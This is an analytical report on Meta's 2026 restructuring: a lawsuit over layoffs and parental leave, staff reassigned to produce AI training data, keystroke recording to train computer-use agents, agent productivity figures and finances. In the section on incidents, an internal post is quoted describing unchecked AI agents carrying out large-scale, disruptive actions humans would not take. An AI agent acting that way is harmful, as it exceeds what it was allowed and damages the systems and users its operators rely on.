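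Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's note for employers, says the lawsuit proves "nothing, yet". On the public evidence, that is right. The plaintiffs describe a realistic mechanism, and Meta acknowledges using a criterion through which it could work, but nobody outside the company has published the rates that would show whether it did.

### The complaints of 2025

After the February 2025 cuts, people posting on Blind made similar complaints, saying that Meta had dismissed them during or after parental leave. In a response to mass layoffs at Meta, Outten & Golden criticized the company's public labelling of the people it dismissed and pointed out that employers may not consider protected leave when choosing whom to lay off. The anonymous posts could not show whether Meta had broken that rule.

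The 2025 cuts relied more on performance reviews than the 2026 cuts, in which past ratings were one of seven criteria. An expert told Fortune (2025) that "low performer" is a "vague umbrella term" that looks objective but is subjective. He said someone can do everything asked of them and still receive the label because the company gave them the wrong work. A manager who has to place a fixed share of a team in the bottom group may find it easiest to choose someone who has been on leave, even without hostility toward leave. This would be hard to detect in a single review, because the manager would record only that the employee had achieved less.

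A separate lawsuit over the 2025 cuts concerns age. The plaintiff, Franchet, received a special award of shares in March 2023 and a rating of "At or Above Expectations" in August 2024, according to Gizmodo. Meta dismissed him as a low performer about six months later. He alleges that the company had introduced a new "lowest performer" category and used a less rigorous review than usual. His case provides no evidence about leave, but if he is right about the review, it weakens Meta's position in the leave dispute, because Doan's declaration presents past ratings as a neutral criterion and those ratings may include some from the same period.

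An employee thinking about having a child could take both years' complaints as a sign that leave raised the risk of being laid off, though neither set established that it did. She could not look up the layoff rate among colleagues who had taken parental leave, but she could read the posts and, from July 2026, learn that many of the people suing Meta had taken pregnancy or parental leave.

### The case in court

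As a condition of working at Meta, the plaintiffs had signed agreements to take disputes to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator hears the case instead of a judge and jury. They therefore asked Judge Orrick only to keep them in their jobs until the arbitrators had ruled on their discrimination claims. They first sought a temporary restraining order, a short emergency measure, and then a longer-lasting preliminary injunction.

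Orrick refused the emergency order on 17 July. In deciding such a request, a judge considers how likely the plaintiffs are to win, whether they will suffer irreparable harm, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and the public interest. Orrick found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", which is a lower standard than showing they would probably win. Federal courts in the western states can accept that lower standard, but only if the plaintiffs also face irreparable harm and the balance of hardship tips sharply in their favour. Orrick found that the balance did not tip in their favour.

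The plaintiffs named five kinds of irreparable harm. Four were the loss of health insurance, protected leave time, unvested equity, and the chance to undo the layoffs once Meta had completed them. Orrick held that arbitrators could later make up for these four with back pay, damages or similar relief. This is the usual legal view, but it assumes that people can wait. An employee who loses her insurance during a pregnancy may eventually recover the cost, but until then she has to find the money or go without some care.

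Orrick treated the fifth, immigration status, differently. Four plaintiffs held Meta-sponsored work visas. Once their employment ended, they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the United States, and they could not work in that time. For someone whose job ended on 22 July, the period would run out on 20 September. Orrick wrote that these conditions "likely constitute irreparable harm" and ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had selected the four.

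The order allowed Meta to go ahead with the separations, but the plaintiffs' lawyers stressed the "serious questions" in a news release quoted by Black (2026) in *'Wave of the Future'*. Orrick had also written that the parties would need to exchange evidence in arbitration "to test the credibility of Meta's declarants", so he had not accepted Doan's account as settled.

Miller (2026) reported in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that Orrick told the hearing on 24 August that the plaintiffs were unlikely to get an injunction, because the record did not persuade him that they would probably win. He also said that their claims were likely better suited to arbitration. Orrick had not found a likelihood of success in July either, so his view of the evidence had probably changed little. His comments on the injunction concerned temporary protection, and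 whether Meta broke the law remained for the arbitrators to decide.

The case attracted attention because it appears to be the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs. Earlier suits dealt with hiring. Job applicants aged 40 and over sued the software company Workday in 2023 over its screening tools, and others sued Eightfold AI in January 2026 over its profiles of candidates. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer whom Black interviewed, expects many more such disputes over the next ten years. He also expects arbitrators to decide the Meta claims in private, with little effect on later cases even if the employees win.

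Arbitration makes claims about unequal effect harder to prove, because the employees cannot combine their claims in a class action and each may have to obtain company-wide figures separately to show a pattern. Christine Webber, a civil rights lawyer, told Reuters that an employee who did show that a system discriminated would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Companies reply that arbitration is faster and cheaper than court, which may be true for a dispute about one person's unpaid bonus, but it is a poor way to find out whether a method applied to 78,000 people treated some of them unfairly.

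The plaintiffs want an independent audit of Meta's layoff decisions, and Orrick noted that they could ask for one in arbitration. An auditor with access to personnel records could compare layoff rates for people with and without recent leave, within each function and level, and check whether ratings dropped after people returned from leave. The audit could settle much of the dispute for the 26, but other employees might never learn the result.

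## Staff moved to AI training and the recording of their computers

On 20 May, Meta sent layoff notices to some employees and emails assigning many others to new AI teams. It moved about 7,000 people that spring, many of them to produce training data for its models. Since April it had also been recording how its American staff used their computers, in order to train AI agents. Many employees concluded that they were training AI to replace them.

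### How Meta picked and moved people

Most of the 7,000 went to Applied AI, an engineering unit Meta had created in March. Maher Saba, a vice president of engineering, ran it and reported to Bosworth. Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) lists other destinations, including the Agent Transformation Accelerator, which was to develop agents that could do tasks staff performed, and Central Analytics, which was to measure productivity.

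Applied AI has around 6,500 engineers and managers according to Shah (2026, *Meta employees clash with leadership over aggressive AI restructuring*), while Tronco (2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*) assigns all 7,000 reassigned employees to it. The lower figure is more likely, because Gale's memo of 18 May divided the 7,000 among several groups.

In April, before the layoffs, Meta started transferring "strong" software engineers into Applied AI, according to a Reuters report carried in Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). Gale wrote in the memo to staff that some transfers had already happened and that other people would hear on 20 May. Staff therefore knew two days ahead that more transfers were coming, but those affected did not know that they would be moved. Most of them learned of their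 transfer from a surprise email, according to the website The State of AI.

In one of the emails, Meta told recipients that it had picked them for their "strong performance" and technical abilities, according to Business Insider's *Inside Meta's Effort to Draft 7,000 Workers Into Its AI Task Force* (2026). The April transfers of strong engineers fit that account. But some of the people in Applied AI had been managers, and Meta was cutting management jobs, so it may have used some transfers to keep people whose old jobs were about to disappear. Meta has not published its selection criteria.

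Employees called the process "the draft" because their only choices were to join the new team or leave the company. Anyone who left would lose unvested equity and normally get no severance. Business Insider found that people reacted with relief, dread or confusion. Relief was understandable on the day of the layoffs, even for someone who did not know what the new work would be.

In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) describes the moves as a blow to software engineers in particular and estimates that they affected 20–30% of Meta's engineers. The 7,000 people moved were 9% of Meta's 78,000 employees, but Orosz's percentage covers only engineers. If all 6,500 people in Applied AI were software engineers, his range would imply that Meta employed about 21,700 to 32,500 of them, or 28–42% of its staff, which is plausible for a software company. The unit also included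 product managers and other managers, so the implied total would be lower. The two figures are compatible, but confirming Orosz's estimate would require a count of Meta's engineers.

### The work in Applied AI

Two employees told Business Insider in May that they expected to do data labelling, which means tagging images or correcting a chatbot's answers by hand. By June, workers were describing more technical but still repetitive work. They wrote coding challenges and test cases, and The State of AI reports that Meta wanted problems its models could not yet solve.

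For example, an engineer might take a small payment program that charges a customer twice if the connection drops, and write an instruction to fix it along with tests that pass only if the customer is charged once. The model attempts the repair many times, a computer runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce code like the attempts that passed. The model learns nothing new from a problem it always solves, and it can't learn by this method from one it never solves, because it has no successful attempt to learn from. The most useful problems are just beyond what the model can do reliably, and their tests have to be good enough to reject code that doesn't fix the fault.

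Writing these problems takes skill, which supports Zuckerberg's case for using his own staff. In a leaked recording of an April meeting, he said that the average Meta employee was significantly more intelligent than the contractors who usually produce training data. He wanted to "enlist" top employees instead and expected this to give Meta a large advantage, though he called the idea a "hypothesis". The State of AI counters that contractors at companies such as Scale AI do the same kind of work for a fraction of the price. This objection is strong for simple labelling but weaker for hard programming problems, which only experienced programmers can write and check.

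But an engineer could be well suited to the work and still hate it. According to The Straits Times, some of the reassigned staff called the tasks "mind-numbing" and said they were automating their own jobs. They had joined Meta to build products and now spent their days setting exercises for a model. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-June that the unit was in open revolt and that Bosworth himself had called the reorganization "atrocious".

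### What the software recorded

Meta announced the recording programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, on 21 April. The software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the computers of employees in the United States. It ran on a list of work-related apps and websites, and occasionally took a screenshot to show what the employee had been looking at. The sites included Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, according to TechTarget, which cites internal messages seen by CNBC.

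The announcement said that Meta's models still struggled with basic parts of using a computer, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". People seldom write down each click they make, so a model trained mainly on text gets few examples of these actions. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a 2024 interview in which Alexandr Wang, who had not yet joined Meta, said that no pool of valuable data for agents was "just sitting around anywhere" and that companies would have to produce it.

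Zuckerberg also defended the recordings by saying that models learn from watching "really smart people do things". This argument is weaker for the recordings than for the programming problems, because a contractor can choose from a dropdown menu as well as a senior engineer. A better argument is that Meta's employees, unlike contractors, already used its internal tools every day, so they were the obvious source of examples if the company wanted agents to operate those tools.

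### From an employee's screen to a training example

Meta has not explained how it used the recordings, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Such data is usually used for imitation learning, in which a model learns to predict what a person did next. In the hypothetical case below, an employee marks a software fault as urgent.

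She opens the fault report in her browser, clicks a menu labelled "Priority", chooses "High" and presses a keyboard shortcut to save. The software logs the time of each action, the position of each click and the keys she presses, and it stores pictures of the screen. At this point the record is only a list of events, such as a click 812 pixels from the left edge and 340 from the top.

The company then has to clean the record. It removes idle mouse movements and should mask names and other private details. It also matches each action to a screenshot from just before it, which is harder if the software takes screenshots only occasionally. If the last screenshot shows the menu closed, for example, the click on "High" seems to land on empty space, and the company has to reconstruct the missing screen or discard that step.

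The record also lacks her intention. A person or another AI model looks at the sequence and writes the instruction that would have produced it, in this case "Set this fault to high priority and save". The company can now divide the sequence into three training examples, all with that instruction:

| Screen shown to the model | Actions so far | Action to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Report with the menu closed | None | Click "Priority" |
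| Report with the menu open | Clicked "Priority" | Click "High" |
| Report marked "High" but not saved | Clicked "Priority", then "High" | Press the shortcut to save |

During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next action. A common measure of its error is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the action the employee took. If that action was "Click 'High'", the error is about 1.6 at a probability of 0.2 and about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this error. After many thousands of examples from different people and programs, the model should be able to find a similar menu on a page that was not in its training data.

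A company might put so much effort into teaching a model to use dropdown menus because small mistakes accumulate over a task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from an error, will complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99% per step increases that to about 90%.

Bosworth wanted the agents to keep learning after they were put to use. In a memo the day before the announcement, he described "a closed loop" in which agents would identify where people had felt the need to intervene and do better next time. If an agent chose "Medium" and the employee changed it to "High", the correction would become another training example. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone acknowledged that the recordings would be part of the data used for this effort.

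### Limits, and why only American staff

Stone said that Meta would use the recordings only to train models and not to assess performance. The employees suing over the layoffs dispute this. He also said that safeguards protected "sensitive content", but did not say which kinds of data Meta would exclude.

At first, employees could not opt out. When one asked, Bosworth replied that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". Staff also pointed out that the software could observe them in Gmail, where they might read messages about their health or money. Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns should not check personal email on a work computer. This is sensible advice for any employer's computer, but it did not protect personal information that reached employees through their work, such as immigration papers for a visa that Meta sponsored.

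The recording covers only American staff, which Platformer attributes to European privacy law and worker protections. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, requires employers to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect only what they need for their purpose. Regulators rarely accept employees' consent as that basis, because employees may not feel free to refuse. In some countries, including Germany, employee representatives also have a say in monitoring technology. American federal law generally lets employers monitor their own computers for business purposes, though some states, such as New York, require them to notify staff.

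European law allows some monitoring of staff, so Platformer goes a little too far in treating it as a ban. But a compulsory programme that recorded keystrokes in Gmail would have been very hard to justify under that law. European law also does not explain why Meta left out its staff in Singapore. Meta may have wanted to begin in one country.

Despite the restriction, the recordings could still include messages from employees outside the United States. If an engineer in California had a chat open with a colleague in Dublin, a picture of her screen would include the colleague's messages. Meta said it had told staff outside the United States when the tool might capture their communications, according to HR Grapevine. Telling them would not by itself give Meta a legal basis for keeping their messages, so the programme could have brought the company into conflict with European regulators even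 though it ran only on American computers.

### What employees objected to

By 18 May more than 1,000 employees had signed a petition against the software. The number passed 1,600 that month and later 1,800, about 2% of the workforce. Meta was choosing whom to lay off while the petition circulated, so some employees who agreed with it probably did not sign.

Employees' most concrete complaint was about privacy. They feared that the software would record passwords, credit card details and immigration documents. Good filtering could reduce this risk but probably not remove it, because the recordings were valuable for showing ordinary work as it happened, and people deal with private matters while they work. Employees also complained that the software drained their laptop batteries and used so much data that they noticed it on their home internet connections, according to *Exclusive-Meta scales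 back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026).

Other employees objected to the data collection itself, however secure the data was. In a widely shared note, one engineer called it exploitation to take training data from a laptop screen without the user's consent, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta owned the laptops and paid for the work done on them, but staff had agreed to do a job for a salary, and a record of how they did it could be useful to Meta long after they had left.

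What management wrote gave employees good reason to fear being replaced. Stone publicly spoke of agents that "help people complete everyday tasks", but Bosworth's internal memo described agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Applied AI's purpose was to build agents that could do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products. Employees who thought that Meta wanted to automate their tasks were right. Automation would not necessarily mean that Meta needed fewer employees, since a company can use the time it saves to make more products, but Project OT suggests that its executives had at least planned for a smaller workforce.

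Platformer compares the programme to Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of timing factory workers with a stopwatch and dividing skilled work into simple motions that lower-paid workers could perform. In both cases, an employer can take over knowledge that used to belong to its workers. The comparison is imperfect, because Taylor's followers used their measurements to make the same workers go faster, whereas Meta said it would not judge anyone by the recordings.

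### The pause in recording

Meta first tried to make the programme more acceptable. On 2 June Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its superintelligence laboratory, told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. His team had also reduced the amount of battery power it used. He wrote that Meta remained confident in its privacy protections. Opponents still wanted Meta to scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

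On 22 June an engineer at Meta warned in a security notice that anyone inside the company could open data from the programme. The engineer mentioned 45,000 tables in Hive, a system for storing very large amounts of data. WIRED reports that the tables included private conversations and "people and performance data". The petition's signatories had warned of such a disclosure in May. Bosworth admitted that the programme had not met the standards in its privacy review, which he had cited in April when employees asked about safeguards.

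The exposure also weakened Meta's promise not to use the recordings in performance assessments, because a manager could have looked at them even if the company kept that promise. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly, and nobody has published evidence that one did. It paused the programme while it investigated, and told the press before its staff, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

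By then Meta had been collecting recordings for about nine weeks. It has not said whether it trained any model on them. On 9 July it released a new model, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reports major gains in computer use. The recordings could have contributed to those gains, but many other sources of data could have too. If Meta did use the recordings, the pause would not undo what the model had learned from them.

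Business Standard reported on 15 September that the programme was still suspended two months after the pause. Meta described it as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. No restart had been reported by early December 2026.

### The return of some engineers

Meta relaxed the reassignments in June by giving people in Applied AI more choice about whether to stay. A spokesperson presented this as flexibility, while The State of AI attributes it to the revolt. Some engineers went back to their previous teams, according to Politis, and others could look for different jobs in the company. The number who left is not public. Going back did not always restore an engineer's earlier situation, since the layoffs and transfers had shrunk many of the old teams.

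There is no sign that Meta had closed Applied AI by December or drafted a second group of staff. Tronco reports that in September Meta was asking some of its engineers whether they would like to manage people again, which suggests that it expected to keep the unit and had found it short of managers.

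## Whether the AI agents delivered

Project OT could work only if AI agents let much smaller teams keep up with their old workload. By the time of the first layoffs, Meta's internal data suggested that the agents were "failing to deliver hoped-for productivity gains", Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. Meta was producing far more code and somewhat more features than a year earlier, but not nearly enough to make up for losing 60% of a team.

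### What Meta measured

Reuters published four figures from internal posts, each a comparison with the year before.

| Measure | Change in a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | +220% | Changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure |
| User-facing changes | +36% | Changes that reached users as new or improved features |
| Major incidents | +40% | Serious technical and security failures, including service disruptions and possible data leaks |
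| Time spent on incidents | +70% | Staff time spent resolving those failures |

*220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the two figures on code to a post Bosworth wrote in early June. Zuckerberg had cancelled the second wave about two weeks before, so if the agents' results influenced him, he must have relied on earlier data. Meta declined to comment on any of the four figures. All four are growth rates, and without the underlying counts nobody outside the company can tell whether 36% more features means a few hundred or many thousands.

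### More code than features

A code change is a set of edits, of any size, that an engineer or an agent submits to the company's software. A 220% increase means that Meta made 3.2 times as many changes as a year earlier, and a 36% increase means that 1.36 times as many features reached users. If the two series are comparable, Meta delivered about 43% as many features per change as before (1.36 divided by 3.2). For example, a company that used to make 1,000 changes to deliver 100 features would now make 3,200 to deliver 136, or about 24 changes per feature instead of 10.

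The two series probably measure different work, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that the agents were producing "volume rather than value". The 220% figure covers internal platforms and infrastructure, the software that Meta's own staff and systems rely on. An engineer may make hundreds of changes there to move old photographs to cheaper storage, which isn't meant to give users anything new.

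Agents may also split their work into smaller changes than people do. If the average change had shrunk to 43% of its former size, the amount of code behind each feature would be the same as before. Staff may also have had a motive to submit more changes. The employees suing Meta allege that dashboards tracked how much each person used AI. Anyone who believed that during the spring layoffs had a reason to run agents on unnecessary work, but there is no published evidence that people did so.

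Counting features also misses some of the value. In the second quarter Meta released its largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, which raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so even a small percentage increase adds many sessions. But few users would notice the change, and a feature count might leave it out while including a new button that hardly anyone presses.

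### Why faster coding brings a smaller gain

Even if the series were perfectly comparable, the gap between them would not prove that the agents wrote useless code. Besides writing code, engineers decide what to build, review each other's work, test it and release it, and agents may speed up only part of this.

Suppose a team spends 38.5 of every 100 working hours writing code and the other 61.5 on everything else. If agents make the coding 3.2 times as fast, it takes 12 hours instead of 38.5. With the other 61.5 hours unchanged, the team needs 73.5 hours for what used to take 100, so it can deliver 36% more features in the same time, which is Meta's figure. Even if the agents wrote code instantly, the other work would still take 61.5 hours, which would limit the gain to 63%.

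Meta has not published how its engineers divide their time, so 38.5 hours is only an estimate chosen to reconcile the two figures, though a believable one. The data are what one would expect if the agents were very good at writing code and little help with anything else.

Features may also lag behind code. A new feature must pass review, testing and a gradual release, and new infrastructure may support products that nobody has built yet. How much this lag explains depends on when the surge in code began. If code changes had been flat until mid-2025 and had then grown at a steady rate, features would have to trail them by almost nine months to be up by only 36%, which is a long time at a company that releases software constantly. If most of the growth came in the spring of 2026, a delay of two or three months could be enough, and many of the missing features would have appeared over the summer.

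The 36% increase fell far short of what a 60% cut required, which was for each remaining person to produce 2.5 times as much. If each person produced 36% more, a team could lose about 26% of its members and still deliver as much as before. Even this estimate is generous to the agents, because it attributes the whole increase to them and assumes that the number of people building features had stayed the same.

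Meta had already used most of that margin. The spring layoffs and transfers took about 15,000 people, or 19% of the workforce, out of their old teams. A second wave half as large would have pushed the total past even the generous estimate.

### Incidents and the time they took

Meta's infrastructure teams reported signs of reliability problems as early as March. In April, an internal post described unchecked agents carrying out "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", according to The Next Web. An agent that misreads an instruction could repeat the mistake in thousands of files within minutes, while an engineer with the same permissions might notice it after damaging a few.

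The post is direct evidence that agents caused some of the trouble. The incident count is weaker evidence. Major incidents rose to 1.4 times their level a year earlier, but code changes rose to 3.2 times theirs, so Meta had about 56% fewer major incidents per change. The rate per user-facing feature was almost the same as before. These ratios are rough because some incidents have nothing to do with new code, but they do not suggest that the average change had become more dangerous.

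The increase in staff time is harder to excuse. If 40% more incidents took 70% more staff time, each incident took about 21% more on average. The failures may have been more serious. Engineers may also have struggled to repair agent-written code, either because no colleague knew it well or because the one who did had left the team.

The 36% already accounts for time spent on incidents, because engineers repairing a failure are not releasing features, but it leaves out the harm the failures did to users and advertisers. The June breach of an AI support tool is poor evidence of how well agents wrote code, because that tool dealt with customers, though the breach did add to the impression that Meta was using AI carelessly.

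### Layoffs, transfers and morale

Engadget sums up the problem with the restructuring plan as "the AI wasn't good enough". Meta was also disrupting its workforce at the time, which could have reduced output and increased failures no matter how good the AI was.

Bosworth wrote his post in early June, so the layoffs of 20 May could have affected only about the last two weeks of the period it covered. The transfers to AI training had begun in April, and Orosz also dates the collapse of Meta's engineering culture to around then. But if the 36% compares one full year with another, even a severe disruption in the last two months would have changed it little. For example, if the teams lost a fifth of their output in April and May, the increase would have been about 41% without that loss.

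If Bosworth was comparing only the latest weeks with the same weeks of 2025, the disruption matters much more, because the same loss would have hidden an increase of 70%. His post, as reported, doesn't make clear which comparison he made. But even 70% is well below the 150% that a team would need to make up for a 60% cut, so disruption alone cannot explain the shortfall against the most ambitious version of the plan.

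The restructuring can explain more of the incidents, but not the warnings in March, which came before the first known transfers. Staff did already know from press reports that large layoffs were possible, and some may have been distracted or looking for other work. From April onwards the causes are hard to separate, because teams were losing experienced people while agents were making more of the changes. Each problem would have made the other worse, since a team that is short of engineers has less time to check what an agent has done.

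Meta could estimate the effect of the pods by comparing similar teams before and after the change, since some units had adopted pods by June and others had not. Engineers could also trace each major incident to the code that caused it and record whether a person or an agent wrote that code. Meta has not published either analysis. Public evidence indicates that the agents raised output and caused some serious failures, but did not come close to doing the work of the people executives had considered removing.

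### What executives told investors

Meta's executives gave investors a more favourable account. On a call in January, the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mainly because engineers had adopted AI coding agents. "Power users" of the tools had increased their output by 80% in a year, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Zuckerberg said on the same call that a single very talented person could now complete projects that used to need big teams.

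Li's 30% may not confirm Bosworth's 36%, although the figures are close. Hers is per engineer up to January, while his is a company total up to about June. Axios does not report how she defined "output". If she counted code, her figure has the same weakness as the 220%.

The 80% gain among power users is less useful for predicting what other engineers would gain. If power users had produced a fifth of all output at the start, their gains would account for 16 of the 30 percentage points, and the remaining engineers would have improved by 17.5%. Power users may also have been unusual before they used agents. Keen and capable engineers tend to try new tools early, and engineers with large new projects have more code to write and more use for help. An engineer who adopted the same tools reluctantly might gain much less.

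By late April Zuckerberg was describing still larger gains. According to Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he told investors that he was seeing more and more cases where one or two people built in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months. If two people do in a week what would have taken two dozen people two months, the work takes two person-weeks instead of about 200, a hundredfold gain. If gains that large had been at all common, the number of features reaching users would have risen by much more than 36%. The cases he gave as examples could still all be true, since a team can build a working prototype very quickly and then need months to make it safe for billions of people.

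He said this in the same month as the internal warning about disruptive agents. Neither the executives' figures nor those in the internal posts are a neutral sample. Executives are not allowed to mislead investors, but they can choose which measures to mention, and Meta was under pressure to justify its spending on AI. Engineers write internal posts about failures in order to fix them.

Meta's claims on the July call were more modest and more specific. Zuckerberg credited AI with helping teams develop products faster and named three recent ones: Instagram Instants; Forum, a separate app for Facebook groups; and Seller, an app for its marketplace. Li said that agents working on ranking posts had produced more launches in the first half of the year, but she didn't say how many. Ranking is a good task for an agent because it can propose a change, test it on a small share of users and read the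 result. Meta gave no new figure for output per engineer on the call.

Some employees evidently felt the tools were saving them time. The Next Web reports that in August, Bosworth told staff to stop citing gains from AI as a reason for time off. But finishing individual tasks sooner doesn't help the company deliver more if the work then has to wait for a busy colleague to review it.

### The July forecast and the autumn results

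When Zuckerberg forecast in July that benefits would come within three to six months, he also told staff that the development of agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Agents could have kept improving steadily without speeding up as he had planned, so this remark is consistent with his telling investors the same month that AI was helping teams to ship faster.

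The forecast is hard to check because he attached no measure to it. A fair test would be whether feature growth had begun to catch up with code growth, and whether incidents had stopped rising. Meta has released no figures on either since the leak.

Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion in October, up 26% from a year earlier, and Zuckerberg said the company was "seeing velocity across the board". That is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the agents delivered, because revenue depends mostly on how many advertisements Meta shows and what it charges for them. Engineers can improve both over time, with or without agents. The 37% fall in operating income is no better as evidence that the agents failed. Operating income would have risen 11% without a legal charge of $9.9 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue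 surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, also attributes the pressure on profit to legal settlements and AI spending.

The results also cover July to September. Three months from the July meeting ended in October, so the results are too early to confirm or refute what he said.

Zuckerberg told investors that Muse Spark 1.1, the July model, was strong at coding and using a computer. By October, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, which it called its first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. It had also launched Muse, an assistant that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up in its first month and a half, and was developing Muse Code for business customers. Meta's engineers could also use other companies' models. Li said the cost of AI bought from other companies was one of the main reasons Meta's expenses rose in the second quarter.

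All of these models came out after Bosworth's June post. The 36% therefore reflects what Meta achieved with the agents of late 2025 and early 2026, in teams still learning to use them, and is no guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. Better models make Zuckerberg's forecast more likely to come true but do not prove that it has, because a capable model still has to fit into the way thousands of engineers review, test and release their work.

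Other companies' experience in 2026 suggests that review remains the difficult step. In September, *The Pulse* reported that Anthropic and Linear, which makes project-planning software, were testing how far agents could fix faults and clean up old code automatically. The agents did better than people might have expected until recently, but people still had to review their code before adding it to the product. The companies ran these trials themselves, and Anthropic sells coding agents, so the account may be too favourable.

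The same newsletter described a human-resources software start-up with 70 engineers. The start-up puts one engineer in charge of each project and says this works well. That is closer to what Zuckerberg wanted. But a company of that size has far less old software to maintain than Meta, and an engineer there can more easily know all the code her agent is changing.

Meta's next quarterly results will cover October to December, most of the period in which Zuckerberg told staff to expect the benefits.

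## AI spending and the cost of staff

AI can lead a company to cut jobs even when it can't do the work, because chips and data centres are paid for from the same budget as salaries. In April, Meta gave this as one of its reasons for the layoffs, writing in a memo that they would help offset other investments. Its financial results for 2026 allow an estimate of how much cutting 8,000 jobs could contribute.

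### Revenue, costs and legal charges

The table below combines the results Meta published in April (Meta, 2026) and July (Meta, 2026) with third-quarter figures from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) and the Altoona Mirror's *Meta Platforms Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars, and percentages compare each quarter with the same quarter of 2025. Operating income is revenue minus running costs, before interest and tax. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which at Meta are mainly data centres and chips.

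| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 56.3 (+33%) | 60.8 (+28%) | 64.6 (+26%) |
| Costs | 33.4 (+35%) | 42.0 (+55%) | 51.6 (+68%) |
| Large one-off charges | None listed | 2.4 legal, 1.2 severance | 9.9 legal |
| Costs without those charges | 33.4 (+35%) | 38.4 (+42%) | 41.7 (+36%) |
| Operating income | 22.9 (+30%) | 18.8 (−8%) | 13.0 (−37%) |
| Operating income without those charges | 22.9 (+30%) | 22.4 (+9%) | 22.9 (+11%) |
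| Capital expenditure | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Employees at the end of the quarter | 77,986 | 75,472 | 66,775 |

The legal charge behind the 37% fall in operating income came from an August settlement with 48 states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. The charge accounts for almost half of the year-over-year increase in third-quarter costs. Gerut reports that Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate.

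Excluding one-off charges, Meta's costs still rose faster than its revenue in percentage terms. Quarterly revenue and costs each grew by $8.3 billion between the first quarter and the third, so Meta sold far more advertising but made no more profit before those charges.

Meta's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital expenditure, turned negative in the third quarter. The settlement explains little of this, because Meta will make most of the payments in later years. Spending on data centres was a much bigger factor, and SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that it had already used almost all the cash the business generated in the second quarter.

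More legal costs may follow. Hours before Meta published its October results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Meta plans to appeal. The order came five months after the layoffs, so it can't have caused them, but Meta had warned investors in April that pending trials might bring a material loss.

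### Higher spending on fewer people

Meta's second-quarter costs were $15.0 billion higher than a year earlier, according to its accounts. Legal charges and severance made up $3.6 billion of the increase. Pay in company shares added $2.8 billion, and depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment and buildings already in use, added $2.0 billion. The remaining $6.5 billion includes cash salaries, electricity and the AI that Meta buys from other companies.

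Share-based pay rose 58%, from $4.8 billion to $7.7 billion, a larger increase than that in depreciation and equal to $11.3 billion at a yearly rate. The number of employees fell by 1% over the same period. In January Meta (2026) had named employee pay as the second-largest source of its cost growth for the year. So Meta's total spending on staff was not falling. It was laying off thousands of people while paying others much more, which fits the reported plan to spend some of the savings on top AI engineers.

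The workforce also shrank by more than the layoffs. Meta (2025) reported 78,450 employees in September 2025, and a year later it had 15% fewer. Since March 2026 alone, the number had fallen by about 11,200. At least 3,200 people must therefore have left for other reasons without being replaced, and probably more, because some of the 8,000 people laid off may still have been on the payroll at the end of September. Meta now had about 5,000 fewer employees than at the end of 2021.

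### What the layoffs save

If each of the 8,000 jobs cost $400,000 a year, including salary, shares, insurance and office space, cutting them would save $3.2 billion a year.

The $400,000 figure is an assumption, and Meta's accounts suggest that it is low for the average employee. Share-based pay in the second quarter was about $101,000 per employee, or just over $400,000 at a yearly rate, before any salary. The same calculation for a year earlier gives about $254,000. But a few very large awards to AI researchers can raise the average a lot, and Meta was unlikely to lay those people off. With salary and other costs added, $400,000 is reasonable for someone with a fairly modest share award. If the people who left were paid like the average employee, $600,000 is a better guess, and the saving would be $4.8 billion.

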